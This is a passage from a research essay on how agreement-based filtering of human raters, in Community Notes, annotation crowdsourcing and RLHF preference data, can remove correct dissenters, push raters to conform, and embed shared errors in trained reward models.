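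In another set of simulations, the bad raters coordinated and attacked only the helpful notes on one side of the viewpoint scale. They had to make up about 20% of the pool to suppress all of those notes, and notes on the other side were unaffected. When honest raters were polarized or preferred to rate notes from one side, as little as 5% of the pool was enough to suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

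### How a minority shifts the consensus

A group this small can succeed because a note needs much more than majority support. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) explains that once the model has subtracted leniency and viewpoint, every remaining rater has equal influence on a note's helpfulness. A note's estimated helpfulness is roughly its average rating minus the general tendency and the raters' average leniency. Truong and colleagues set the general tendency to 0.17 and the average leniency to 0.25, so a note needs an average rating above about 0.82 for its estimate to exceed 0.4.

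Take a note that 90% of honest raters would mark Helpful and the rest Not Helpful. With no bad raters, its average rating is 0.90 and its estimated helpfulness is 0.48, so X would publish it. Bad raters do the reverse, so only 10% of them mark it Helpful. If they make up 12% of the people who rate it, the average becomes

$$0.88 \times 0.90 + 0.12 \times 0.10 = 0.804$$

The estimate drops to about 0.38, and the note stays hidden even though 80% of its raters called it helpful. This calculation shows why 12% can be enough to keep a note hidden, but it doesn't give the exact percentage needed because it leaves out several details, such as how the model pulls uncertain estimates toward zero.

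Bad raters can escape the filter without getting any good notes labeled Not Helpful, if there are enough of them in the first round to push helpful notes down to "Needs More Ratings". For example, suppose a rater has valid ratings on 12 notes, six with Helpful status and six with Not Helpful status, and marked all 12 Not Helpful. The filter would remove this rater, who scores 0.5. But if the six helpful notes drop to "Needs More Ratings", they no longer count toward the score, so the same rater matches the status of all six remaining notes and scores 1.

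Truong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the filter's failure, but the error rates were largely the same when they switched the filter off. This suggests that the bad raters overwhelm the note estimates directly, and that the filter fails mostly as a result. It also means that the filter gave little protection in these simulations, even when it removed most of the bad raters.

Goyal and colleagues propose a more gradual approach, in which each rater has a weight $\rho_u$ that multiplies the note's helpfulness:

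$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u i_n + f_u f_n$$

The model gives more weight to people whose ratings, once adjusted for leniency and viewpoint, follow the estimated helpfulness of notes. In tests on 45 million real ratings, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the current model to reach the same accuracy on heavily rated notes, and simulated attacks distorted its estimates less. Real notes have no known correct answers, so accuracy here means closeness to the estimate that many more ratings would produce. The weight still depends on agreement with other raters, so a statistician who kept rejecting popular but mistaken notes would lose influence under this system too.

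### How far the result carries over

The bad raters in these simulations know which notes are helpful and misrate them on purpose, unlike people who share an error. The filter uses only the ratings, so it would treat both groups the same way if they gave the same ratings. But people who are sincerely mistaken are unlikely to misrate every helpful note and no others. The 12% figure is therefore close to a worst case, and a shared error that affected only some notes would do less damage.

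It is also less certain than the 20% figure, because Truong and colleagues simulated only one dataset for each combination of settings, compared with 100 for each share of coordinated raters. But they built the data to fit the algorithm's assumptions, including a single scale of viewpoints, so the test was in some ways easier than real use. Even with no bad raters and no polarization, the algorithm failed to publish at least 30% of the helpful notes.

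Real ratings also show that a few people can change notes' statuses. Nudo and colleagues reran X's algorithm on the full public dataset without the ten most active raters. Of 152,565 published notes, 4,587 lost their Helpful status, and 7,768 other notes stopped being Not Helpful. Some of these notes may have changed only because they had fewer ratings, and nothing suggests the ten raters were dishonest. But the filter scores everyone else against these statuses, so ten people's rating habits can affect who passes.

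Truong and colleagues report that in the simulations with coordinated attackers, most of the raters the filter removed were honest, even when it caught a good portion of the attackers. This can happen even if the filter removes only a small share of the honest raters, because they far outnumber the bad ones. If 5% of the 10,750 raters were bad, there would be about 540 bad raters and 10,200 honest ones. A filter that removed every bad rater and just over 5% of the honest ones would then remove more honest raters than bad ones.

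The paper doesn't report why those honest raters failed or whether they were more accurate than the ones who passed. Some may have been unusually strict or lenient, since the simulated raters varied in leniency as well as viewpoint. None of them had special knowledge that would make them right where most honest people were wrong, so the simulations can't show how the filter would affect a group like the thirty careful raters.

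## Evidence on who is removed

Studies of real raters come closer than simulations to showing whether filters remove people who are right. Some show whom a filter removes and others show how often a majority is wrong, but the two kinds of study use different tasks.

### Filters that remove attentive raters

Testing a filter requires answers from raters already identified as spammers, and Fleisig and colleagues had these for the two datasets mentioned earlier. DICES-350, the collection of harmful-language ratings, has 350 items rated on a three-point scale, and 19 of its 123 raters were identified as spammers. The survey of Mechanical Turk workers has 16 questions on a seven-point scale, and 40 of its 207 workers were identified as spammers. The datasets' creators identified them using manual checks, attention checks, the raters' answers and data such as time spent.

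The researchers scored every rater by MACE's competence parameter, CrowdTruth's worker quality score and average kappa, and added random scores for comparison. For each method, they treated the lowest scorers as spammers and counted how many raters overall this classified correctly. They repeated this with more and more raters treated as spammers.

A project that removes nobody classifies every genuine rater correctly and every spammer wrongly, so its accuracy is 85% on DICES and 81% on the survey. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification, and removing a genuine rater subtracts one. Removing people therefore improves accuracy only if more than half of them are spammers.

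On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. At least half of the removed workers would have been genuine, whichever method a project used and however many workers it removed. On DICES, kappa and MACE did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than about 10% of the raters. CrowdTruth, like random removal, quickly did worse than removing nobody.

The best results came from removing only the lowest 2–4% of raters. On DICES that is at most five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers would remain in the data.

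Removing more raters also distorted the labels. Fleisig and colleagues compared the remaining raters' average answer for each item with the average of all the genuine raters. On the survey, the difference hardly changed until a method had removed about 5% of the workers, and then it grew. On DICES, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other methods. Even a project that knew 15% of its raters were spammers, and removed the lowest-scoring 15%, would be well past the point where filtering did more harm than good.

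Because these are matters of opinion, the study can't show whether the attentive people removed were right. It measures error as the distance from genuine raters' average opinion, so if they all shared a mistake, a filter that preserved it would appear to have no error.

The spammer labels may also contain errors. An attentive rater can fail an attention check for an innocent reason, and because the creators based the labels partly on raters' answers, they may have marked some honest raters with unusual answers as spammers. If so, the filters removed even more genuine raters than the figures indicate.

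### Why spammers who repeat one answer survive

Most spammers in both datasets gave answers that resembled everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas agreement scores work best against people who click at random.

Fleisig and colleagues confirmed this with simulated spammers. When the spammers answered at random, all three methods did better than removing nobody. When the spammers always gave the most common answer in the dataset, CrowdTruth and average kappa failed on both datasets. MACE identified all of these spammers on DICES but failed on the survey, where that answer was also the most common one for most individual questions. MACE treated it as correct, so the spammers seemed to be right every time and the genuine workers seemed less competent.

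A spammer can agree with genuine raters more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each genuine rater answers "no" with probability 0.6 and "yes" with probability 0.4 on every item, independently of the others. Two of them agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the items. A spammer who always clicks "no" agrees with each of them on 60%, so the spammer gets the highest score in the pool. Correcting for chance doesn't help because kappa is zero for both the spammer and the genuine raters. The spammer in the ten-answer example, who approved everything, came last only because the other raters mostly agreed with each other.

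Repeating one answer can also work on factual tasks if that answer is usually correct. Char (2018), in *Inferring the ground truth through crowdsourcing*, gives an example, drawing on El Maarry and colleagues' *A Majority of Wrongs Doesn't Make It Right* (2015). If raters have to say whether pictures contain a dog, and few do, a rater who always says no will usually be right but will find no dogs. Char adds that majority voting gets weaker as the share of spammers rises.

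In the worked example with 100 raters, a filter could keep such a spammer and remove the careful raters. Suppose the 1,000 items are pieces of code, the 200 misleading ones all have flaws that most raters miss, and 85% of the ordinary ones are correct. A spammer who approves everything matches the majority on 680 ordinary items and all 200 misleading ones, for an agreement score of 88%. The careful raters score 78%. A threshold of 85% would therefore remove all thirty careful raters, who are right on 94% of the items, and keep the spammer, who is right on 68%.

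### Uneven removal across political groups

A filter that removes people who disagree may remove more people from some groups than from others. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, checked this for political leaning in two datasets. In one, 726 raters judged whether YouTube comments on American cable news videos were offensive. In the other, 803 raters judged the toxicity of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The researchers removed everyone whose CrowdTruth score was below 0.1, a cutoff they chose after looking at the distribution of scores.

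| Raters removed | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments | 8 of 247 (3.2%) | 9 of 262 (3.4%) | 8 of 217 (3.7%) |
| Twitter, Reddit and 4chan comments | 3 of 352 (0.9%) | 12 of 232 (5.2%) | 2 of 219 (0.9%) |

The same rule treated the groups almost equally in the first dataset but removed Republicans at nearly six times the rate of the others in the second. Pandita and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. If removal were unrelated to politics, the probability that at least 12 of the 17 people removed would be Republicans is less than one in a thousand. That figure is rough because each rater in the second dataset judged only about 20 comments alongside at most four other people, so a rater's score depended heavily on who those people were.

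There were slightly fewer Independents than Republicans, but the filter removed only two Independents, so the Republicans' smaller numbers don't explain the difference. Republicans also agreed less with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.185, compared with 0.283 for Democrats and 0.292 for Independents. After the filter removed the twelve, the Republicans' alpha rose to 0.307, the highest of the three.

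The twelve also answered differently from other Republicans, so they were probably not a group with a shared outlook that the other raters rejected. Some may have been careless, and some may have sincerely held unusual views.

Removing raters can affect much of a dataset even when the removal is spread evenly. The 25 raters removed from the YouTube data had supplied about 5% of the ratings, but those ratings covered 60% of the comments. After their removal, agreement rose on nearly every measure.

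### Dissent by the people a statement targets

Pandita and colleagues also mention "dog whistles", coded insults that most people don't notice. A coded insult has a meaning whether or not a rater knows it, so recognizing one depends more on knowledge than on opinion. If only a few raters know the code, those raters will be correct dissenters.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that members of the targeted group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement is harmful, because they would suffer the harm and have the most experience of it. The second reason concerns accuracy, and the paper supports it by citing a study of gang-related tweets in which people familiar with the community's language made better-informed judgments than raters without that background.

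Better-informed raters sometimes see less harm. *When the Majority is Wrong* also cites research in which less experienced raters labeled more text as hate speech than experienced ones did. In another study, raters were less likely to call text in African-American English offensive when researchers told them the dialect. A rater who already knew the dialect could have been a correct dissenter by rating the text as inoffensive.

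Members of a group don't always agree about statements that target them. Pandita and colleagues describe a comment that mocked Democrats over abortion and Covid deaths. All the Independents and 78% of the Republicans who rated it called it offensive, but only 66% of the Democrats did. The researchers picked this one comment as an illustration, but it shows why belonging to a group isn't enough to make a rater right.

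Fleisig, Abebe and Klein built a model to predict each person's ratings, using the collection from which Pandita and colleagues took their second dataset. With only the text of a comment, the model was off by an average of 0.88 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding the raters' demographic details and their answers to a survey about online content reduced this to 0.69. For the average rating given by members of the targeted group, the error fell from 0.76 to 0.59. Some disagreement therefore depends on who the rater is, so careless clicking can't explain all of it. These results don't show whether the raters were right, because the model predicted only what they would say.

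Small groups can rarely change a majority label. If a group makes up 10% of the pool and five random raters judge each comment, its members will form a majority on fewer than 1% of comments. They may still avoid removal, because raters in this collection judged about 20 comments each, and someone who dissented only on the one or two that targeted their own group would lose 5 to 10 points of agreement. That could put them below a strict threshold but not a lenient one. The risk of removal would be greater in a project that collected many statements about the same group.

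### Majorities checked against better answers

On some tasks, researchers have compared the majority answer with a more reliable one. In *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015) studied Galaxy Zoo 2, where volunteers classify images of galaxies. They examined volunteers' labels of each object as smooth, a disk or an artifact. The majority of 20 volunteers gave the wrong answer for 23% of the images.

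The correct answers came from a procedure that experts designed after comparing volunteers' classifications with their own. The check is indirect because the experts did not classify every galaxy themselves, but it doesn't depend on the majority being right.

The mistakes followed a pattern. For instance, the majority called too few galaxies smooth over most of the range of galaxy sizes. Kamar and colleagues trained a model on the volunteers' votes, 52 automatically measured image features and correct labels for half of the galaxies. In one test with 1,000 galaxies, the model correctly classified 75% of those the majority got wrong. The model could not have done this if the volunteers' errors were unrelated to the images.

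When the researchers increased the number of votes per galaxy above three, Dawid–Skene and several similar models became less accurate. These models didn't use the image features, so when raters made the same mistake, each repeated vote counted as further evidence for the wrong label.

The majority got 23% of the images wrong, and every volunteer who answered one of those images correctly was a correct dissenter. A filter would remove volunteers for those answers only if the same people were right on many such images. If different volunteers were right each time, everyone's agreement score would fall by about the same amount.

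Under the reversal condition in the worked example, with 23% of the images misleading, a better group of volunteers ranks lower if its advantage on misleading images is more than about 3.3 times its advantage on the rest. A group that was 2 points more accurate on ordinary images would need to be about 7 points more accurate on misleading ones to rank lower. That seems quite possible for people who know how size or distance affects a galaxy's appearance, but Kamar and colleagues did not test whether such a group existed.

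Expert panels make fewer mistakes, but they still miss some cases. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (2017) compared doctors' grades for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, with grades that retina specialists agreed on through adjudication. The table shows how well each detected moderate or worse disease.

| Grader | Share of diseased eyes found | Share of other eyes cleared |
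|---|---|---|
| Retina specialist A, alone | 74.6% | 99.1% |
| Retina specialist B, alone | 74.4% | 99.3% |
| Majority of retina specialists | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Majority of ophthalmologists | 83.8% | 98.1% |

The specialists' majority did much better than either of these two specialists alone, which is a good reason to use majorities as reference answers. But it missed 12% of the cases that the specialists later agreed on. In many of those cases, one specialist had presumably seen the disease and persuaded the others during adjudication. If the project had used the majority vote as the reference answer, that specialist's correct answer would have been marked wrong.

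Suppose 200 of 1,000 images show moderate or worse disease. The specialists' majority would miss about 24 of them and wrongly report disease in about 5 others, so it would be wrong on about 3% of the images. That is probably too few errors to rank better specialists below worse ones, which would require the better specialists' advantage on those images to be more than 30 times their advantage on the rest. The individual answers still matter because most of the majority's mistakes are missed disease.

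These figures depend on the adjudicated grades being right. The same specialists set those grades and cast the earlier votes that the study assessed, so a mistake they still shared after discussion would count as correct. A persuasive specialist could also have talked the others into a mistake.

*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) reports that majority voting performs very well when each item has at least five answers and most raters are good. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi, 2019) examines the opposite situation, where non-experts greatly outnumber a few experts and most methods of combining answers fail. The two findings are compatible because a rater who does well on ordinary items may lack the knowledge needed for misleading ones.

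### The accuracy of the removed raters

To show that a filter removes correct dissenters, a study would need to identify the people removed and check whether their answers were right. Each of the studies above does at most one of these.

| Data | Shows whom a filter removes | Has answers to check against |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful language and workers' opinions | Yes, including known spammers | No |
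| Offensive and toxic comments | Yes, by political leaning | No |
| Ratings by members of targeted groups | No | No |
| Galaxy images | No | Yes, from an expert procedure |
| Eye images | No | Yes, from the specialists' consensus |

The first row is the strongest evidence that filters fail to distinguish disagreement from carelessness, and the galaxy data best support the claim that large majorities can share errors. Together they make it plausible that filters remove correct dissenters. They can't show how often this happens, because the filters were applied to matters of opinion and not to the volunteers who classified galaxies.

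Kurvers and colleagues compared agreement with accuracy in four datasets, which allow a rough estimate of how many of the people removed by filtering are accurate. The estimate assumes that agreement and accuracy both follow bell curves, with the correlations they reported, and that a project removes the 10% of its people who agree least with the others. Among the radiologists reading mammograms, about 12% of those removed would be more accurate than the median radiologist. Among the dermatologists, forecasters and students, the figure would be less than 1%.

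This is good evidence for filtering on tasks like those. But the estimate doesn't carry over to a task like the worked example, where agreement and accuracy are negatively correlated.

Public data can't settle whether filtering raters of language models removes correct dissenters. Fleisig and colleagues considered two well-known preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but neither identifies any spammers. The creators of three other datasets they considered had removed only one rater from each. For several more, the removed raters' answers no longer existed or the creators could not share them. One of these was Phrase Detectives, where some raters had admitted to spamming. Their answers would have given researchers a rare way to check the spammer labels that projects assign.

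Projects could keep the answers of removed raters at almost no cost. They could then ask an expert to judge a sample of the items on which those raters disagreed with the majority, without telling the expert who gave which answer. Until projects do this and publish the results, nobody can say what share of the raters dismissed for disagreeing were right.

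## How raters respond to being scored on agreement

Agreement scoring changes a pool of raters by *selection*, when the project dismisses people who disagree, and by *adaptation*, when the people who stay start giving the answers they expect from others. If the project keeps the answers of removed raters, an expert can later check the dissent they recorded. Adaptation leaves no dissent to check, because a rater who saw a bug, for example, recorded that there was none.

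### The incentive to stay silent

Suppose a rater is 90% sure that a piece of code has a bug but expects only 30% of the other raters to report it. If the project compares the rater's answer with one randomly chosen colleague's, reporting the bug has a 30% chance of matching and approving the code has a 70% chance. Comparing the answer with the majority's strengthens the incentive to approve the code. If five colleagues judge independently, at least three will report the bug only about 16% of the time, so approving the code will match the majority about 84% of the time.

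The rater's 90% confidence doesn't affect either calculation, and 99% confidence wouldn't either unless it also changed what the rater expected colleagues to say. A gold question with the right answer reverses the incentive, because reporting the bug then has a 90% chance of matching that answer.

In the worked example with 100 raters, an honest careful rater agrees with the majority on 78% of items and falls below the 85% threshold. Now suppose this rater can tell what most people will answer on the misleading items, and gives that answer on half of them:

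$$\text{agreement: } 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.10) = 0.87$$

$$\text{accuracy: } 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times (0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.90) = 0.85$$

The rater keeps the job, but accuracy falls from 94% to 85%. Copying on about 39% of the misleading items would have been enough to pass. A rater who copied on all of them would score 96% on agreement, higher than the typical raters, but would be right on only 76% of items, slightly fewer than the typical raters.

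If all thirty careful raters copy on half of the misleading items, each choosing which half separately, the project loses much of what it would lose by removing them:

| What the careful raters do | Misleading items that panels of three get right | Misleading items on which over 20% of the pool dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and answer honestly | 53 of 200 | Practically all |
| Stay and copy on half | 22 of 200 | About half |
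| Leave the pool | 6 of 200 | Fewer than one |

Copying only works if raters know what others will miss, and retraining on wrong gold answers can teach them that.

Some raters will defer sincerely, and they are often right to. If three colleagues who are each 80% accurate all approve the code, and their errors are independent, a rater who was 90% sure of a bug should be only about 12% sure after learning this. But if all three ran the same two obvious tests, their approval is much weaker evidence. A rater can't tell from a low agreement score whether the others' errors are independent.

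### Paying for matching answers

An *output agreement* mechanism rewards people according to how closely their answers match. A well-known example is the ESP Game, in which two players see the same image and score points when they type the same word. The game has produced labels for more than 100 million images. In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, Waggoner and Chen (2013) prove that such mechanisms can elicit the answer that is correct according to the players' common knowledge, meaning what they all know, all know that the others know, and so on. Common knowledge is enough to label most pictures of dogs correctly.

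Suppose code can be plainly broken, secure, or insecure in a way that obvious tests miss. A generalist recognizes plainly broken code but can't tell the other two apart, while a security specialist can. The generalist will give the same answer for secure code and for code with a hidden flaw, so a specialist who wants to match must do the same. Paying raters to match therefore wastes the knowledge the specialist was hired for.

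Scoring raters on agreement also rewards them for not reading the code. If every rater approves everything, they all match every time, and anyone who starts reading can only lower their score. Game theorists call this an *uninformative equilibrium* because nobody can gain by changing their behavior alone and the answers contain no information about the items. Waggoner and Chen show that almost all rules that pay raters without checking their answers against correct ones have such equilibria. They also prove that no such rule can make honesty the best strategy unless its designer knows or assumes something about the raters' information.

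### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a way to pay raters without rewarding them simply for agreeing. In its example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if its quality is high and 45% of the time if it is low. A buyer who has a bad experience should conclude that the product is probably low quality, but should still estimate a 54% chance that the next buyer will have a good experience. If the site pays buyers for matching the next buyer's report, this buyer can expect to earn more by reporting a good experience.

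Under peer prediction, the site uses each report to forecast what another buyer will say, and pays the first buyer according to how good the forecast turns out to be. One suitable score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report. If the buyer honestly reports a bad experience, the site forecasts a good report with probability 0.54. If the buyer falsely reports a good one, the forecast rises to 0.71, which is too high. The expected scores are

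$$\text{honest: } 0.54 \ln 0.54 + 0.46 \ln 0.46 = -0.69$$

$$\text{false: } 0.54 \ln 0.71 + 0.46 \ln 0.29 = -0.75$$

An honest report scores higher than a dishonest one, even though the buyer expects to be in the minority. This holds if other buyers are honest too, the site knows how often each kind of product produces each kind of experience, and the site can infer from the report everything the buyer knows about what others will say.

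A shared error breaks that last condition. Suppose a project bases its forecasts on ordinary code, half of which is flawed, and two raters agree on this code about 90% of the time. When a rater reports a hidden bug, the project forecasts a 0.9 probability that another rater will report it too. The rater knows that the probability is only 0.3 and so expects a score of −1.64 for reporting the bug and −0.76 for approving the code, which means that staying silent again gives the higher expected score.

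Miller and colleagues recognize this limit and compare it to the problem of "yes men", employees who say what they know the boss is likely to think. They suggest choosing questions for which such extra knowledge doesn't help predict other people's answers. For instance, a panel of economists and computer scientists could rate a proposal separately from the perspective of each discipline. Such questions are hard to find for a hidden flaw, because a specialist who sees the flaw thereby learns that others will miss it.

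Another option is to ask raters what they expect others to say. The method in Prelec's *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004) gives high scores to answers that are more common than people predicted, not to the most common answers. If 30% of raters report a bug and the average prediction was 10%, reporting it can score well even though most raters approved the code. The guarantee of honesty requires a very large number of raters per item, which few projects can afford.

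### Subtracting the agreement expected anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed a payment rule for yes/no questions that needs only a few raters per item. It is aimed at raters who could do careful work but might not bother. The reward for one answer is

$$R = A - B$$

$A$ is 1 if the rater matches a randomly chosen colleague on the item and 0 otherwise. $B$ is the agreement expected by chance, as in Cohen's kappa, except that the project estimates it from other items. If everyone approves everything, $A$ and $B$ are both 1 and nobody earns anything. If half the ordinary items in the worked example are flawed, two honest raters match on 90.5% of them and would match on 50% by chance, so each earns an average of 0.405 per item. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and answering honestly is an equilibrium, and that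 no other equilibrium pays more.

The formula also protects some dissenters. Let $q$ be the probability that a colleague reports a bug on this item, and $y$ the share of all items on which colleagues report one. Reporting a bug affects both the match on this item and the deductions on the rater's other items. Adding these effects together, reporting the bug earns more than approving the code by

$$2(q - y)$$

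A rater therefore gains by reporting a bug whenever colleagues are more likely than usual to report one, even if most of them won't. A rater who expects 30% of colleagues to report this bug gains by reporting it if colleagues report bugs on 10% of items overall, but loses if they report bugs on 40%.

In the worked example, suppose the misleading items are all flawed code that looks correct, and about 34% of raters report the flaw in each. If half of the ordinary items are also flawed, raters report flaws on 47% of all items, so a careful rater earns more by staying silent. If only 15% of the ordinary items are flawed, raters report flaws on 22% of all items, and a careful rater earns more by reporting the flaw. Even then, if a filter has already removed the careful raters, only 10% of the remaining raters report each hidden flaw, against 17% for items overall, so a newcomer who spotted one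 would lose by reporting it.

The proof assumes that every rater who makes an effort is right at least half the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest testing raters beforehand to make sure of this. Typical raters in the worked example would pass such a test with a score of 78%, although they are right on only 10% of the misleading items.

### Cheap signals and spot checks

Raters can also agree because they all judged by something easy to notice. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay takes work, but its length and formatting are visible at a glance. If all the students grade by length, their grades will match well and they will save effort. The paper proves that any payment rule based only on raters' reports, without prior knowledge of how those reports relate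 to quality, will sometimes pay everyone more for using the easy signal, because the rule can't distinguish between signals. Raters judging the "/safedir" function could similarly save effort by trying one path inside the directory and one outside it, and they may settle on this method without intending to cheat.

The proposed remedy is to have a trusted evaluator judge a random sample of the items, pay raters for matching that evaluator, and pay a fixed amount for everything else. Gao and colleagues show that this requires fewer trusted judgments than adding spot checks to any of the peer-prediction rules they examined. The rater who is 90% sure of a bug illustrates why. Suppose the project checks a share $s$ of items and pays for matching a random colleague on the rest. Reporting the bug pays more only if

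$$0.9s + 0.3(1-s) > 0.1s + 0.7(1-s)$$

which means that the project must check more than a third of all items. With a fixed payment for unchecked items, even a small chance of a check favors reporting, at least for a rater who has already read the code. Getting raters to read the code in the first place takes more checks or larger rewards. None of this works if the trusted evaluator also misses the bug.

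### An experiment with candy

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested a form of peer prediction on more than 3,000 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants played children who each received a piece of candy from the same house and saw only their own piece. The house was one of two types, which gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions. Each player told a clown which kind of candy they had received and was paid an amount that depended on everyone's claims. Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of the others' earlier claims.

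Under one of the paper's payment rules, honest players would earn an average of $0.91 a round, while players who always made the same claim would earn $1.20 or $1.50. When rules rewarded coordination like this, most players coordinated on claims that revealed nothing about their candy. When other rules made it unprofitable for everyone to make the same claim, players stopped doing so but still didn't become honest. Without peer prediction, most players consistently told the truth.

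This experiment is good evidence that people notice when agreement pays and change their reports, but weaker evidence about rating projects, where raters rarely see a table of payments or their colleagues' past answers. The instructions also told players that false claims were acceptable, to counter workers' tendency to associate misbehavior with rejection. No player had to choose between a correct answer and a popular mistake, so the experiment can't show how many careful raters would hide a bug.

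Other experiments have had better results. *Trick or Treat* describes a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when researchers used Prelec's scoring method than when they didn't. Incentives to be honest may matter more when people are asked to admit something embarrassing than when they are asked about candy.

### How crowdworkers avoid rejection

On Mechanical Turk, requesters, who post the tasks, can refuse to pay for an answer and still keep it. In *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analyzed 1,092 comments by 391 American workers about the site's terms. Of these comments, 437 concerned rejection, a high share that partly reflects the researchers' choice of topics, which included the right to reject work without paying. Workers accepted that some rejections were fair but complained about broken tasks, unclear standards and requesters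 who never replied.

To protect themselves, the workers avoided unfamiliar requesters and preferred short, simple tasks with clear criteria. Raters can therefore drop out of a project before it has scored anyone. A careful worker who expects trouble over a difficult code review may never accept the task, leaving no low score or dismissal in the project's records.

Other workers adjusted what they submitted. One used a character counter to write 50 characters more than the required minimum. Another said that many workers spend hours researching how to avoid unfair rejections instead of doing better work. These comments show that workers closely watch how requesters judge them, but McInnis and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed an answer they believed was correct.

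A rejection also affects which tasks a worker can get later, because many requesters accept only workers with high approval rates. One rejection excludes anyone who has completed fewer than 34 tasks if the requester requires a 97% rate, or fewer than 100 if the requester requires 99%. Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021) point out that some requesters reject work in bulk when they don't get the results they expect, which lowers the approval rates of good and bad workers alike. A worker who has been through this has a strong reason to give the expected answer.

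*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed American workers and kept 148 of 207 responses after removing spam and incomplete answers. Workers reported that when a task had a minimum response time, they often did other things until the time was up. One worker, faced with a survey that threatened to reject people who answered too fast, wrote on a forum that they "made some lunch, checked my text messages then submitted". Waiting like this also weakens filters that use short response times as a second sign of carelessness, since spammers can learn to do the same.

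## What filtered labels do to a trained model

Raters' independent errors tend to cancel out in training, as they do in a vote, but a model learns the errors that raters share. Removing the raters who correctly disagreed reinforces those shared errors.

### From votes to rewards

In the usual form of RLHF, raters choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers adjust the reward model until its scores, called rewards, predict the raters' choices. The standard way to connect the two is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

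$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} \qquad \text{so} \qquad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If raters split evenly, the gap is zero. If 90% of them prefer A, it is 2.20.

When the developers then train the language model to earn high rewards, they also penalize it for moving away from its starting behavior. The size of the penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a KL coefficient $\lambda$. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the known solution to this problem. The best possible model gives each response $y$ a probability of

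$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the starting model. For a prompt with just two possible responses, one right and one wrong, the two formulas combine into

$$\text{odds of the wrong response} = \text{starting odds} \times \left(\frac{\text{votes for wrong}}{\text{votes for right}}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

If the model starts out equally likely to give each response and the coefficient is 1, the trained model gives each response as often as raters chose it. A smaller coefficient exaggerates the raters' preference.

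### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose 95% of raters choose the right response in an ordinary comparison. If a quarter of the pool were spammers who clicked at random, the right response's share would fall to 84% and the reward gap in its favor would fall from 2.94 to 1.64. With even starting odds and a coefficient of 0.5, the trained model would give the right response 96% of the time, compared with 99.7% without the spam.

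Most projects collect only a few votes per comparison, but a reward model can also average over similar comparisons. This helps when one rater misclicks on a piece of code, because other raters will usually label similar code correctly. It doesn't help when most raters approve every path check like the one in the "/safedir" function, because the similar examples repeat the mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that shared working conditions could also produce such correlated errors, but offers no experiment to show this.

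Reward models withstand a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained them on preference data with random label noise and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The models scored 0.804 with 25% noise, 0.757 with 50% and 0.722 with 75%. Their score fell close to chance, at 0.532, only when all the labels were random.

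Labels that are wrong in a consistent direction do more harm than labels that are wrong at random. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked comparisons by the estimated strength of the preference and trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the lowest-ranked comparisons, which the researchers classed as incorrectly labeled, did worse than random guessing, while those trained on ambiguous comparisons did about as well as guessing. Because the researchers had grouped the bad labels together, the result shows the effect of consistent errors but not how often they occur.

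Random errors can still harm a trained model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic rewards, which mostly come from programs such as answer checkers or test suites. In one study, a model reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 76% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when only 30% were flipped. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error, since even 20–30% wrong annotations measurably reduced accuracy. But those annotations were a model's own wrong answers, not random noise. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

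They also describe a measure that helps explain why an average error rate can mislead. It equals one minus the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, minus the share of right answers it rejects. When errors are random, a model improves if this number is positive and gets worse if it is negative.

In the worked example, if raters make both kinds of mistake equally often, the measure is 0.90 on the ordinary items and −0.32 on the misleading ones. Over all 1,000 items it is 0.66, which looks good. Removing the careful raters lowers the overall figure only to 0.56, but it lowers the figure for misleading items to −0.80.

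### Training on the worked example

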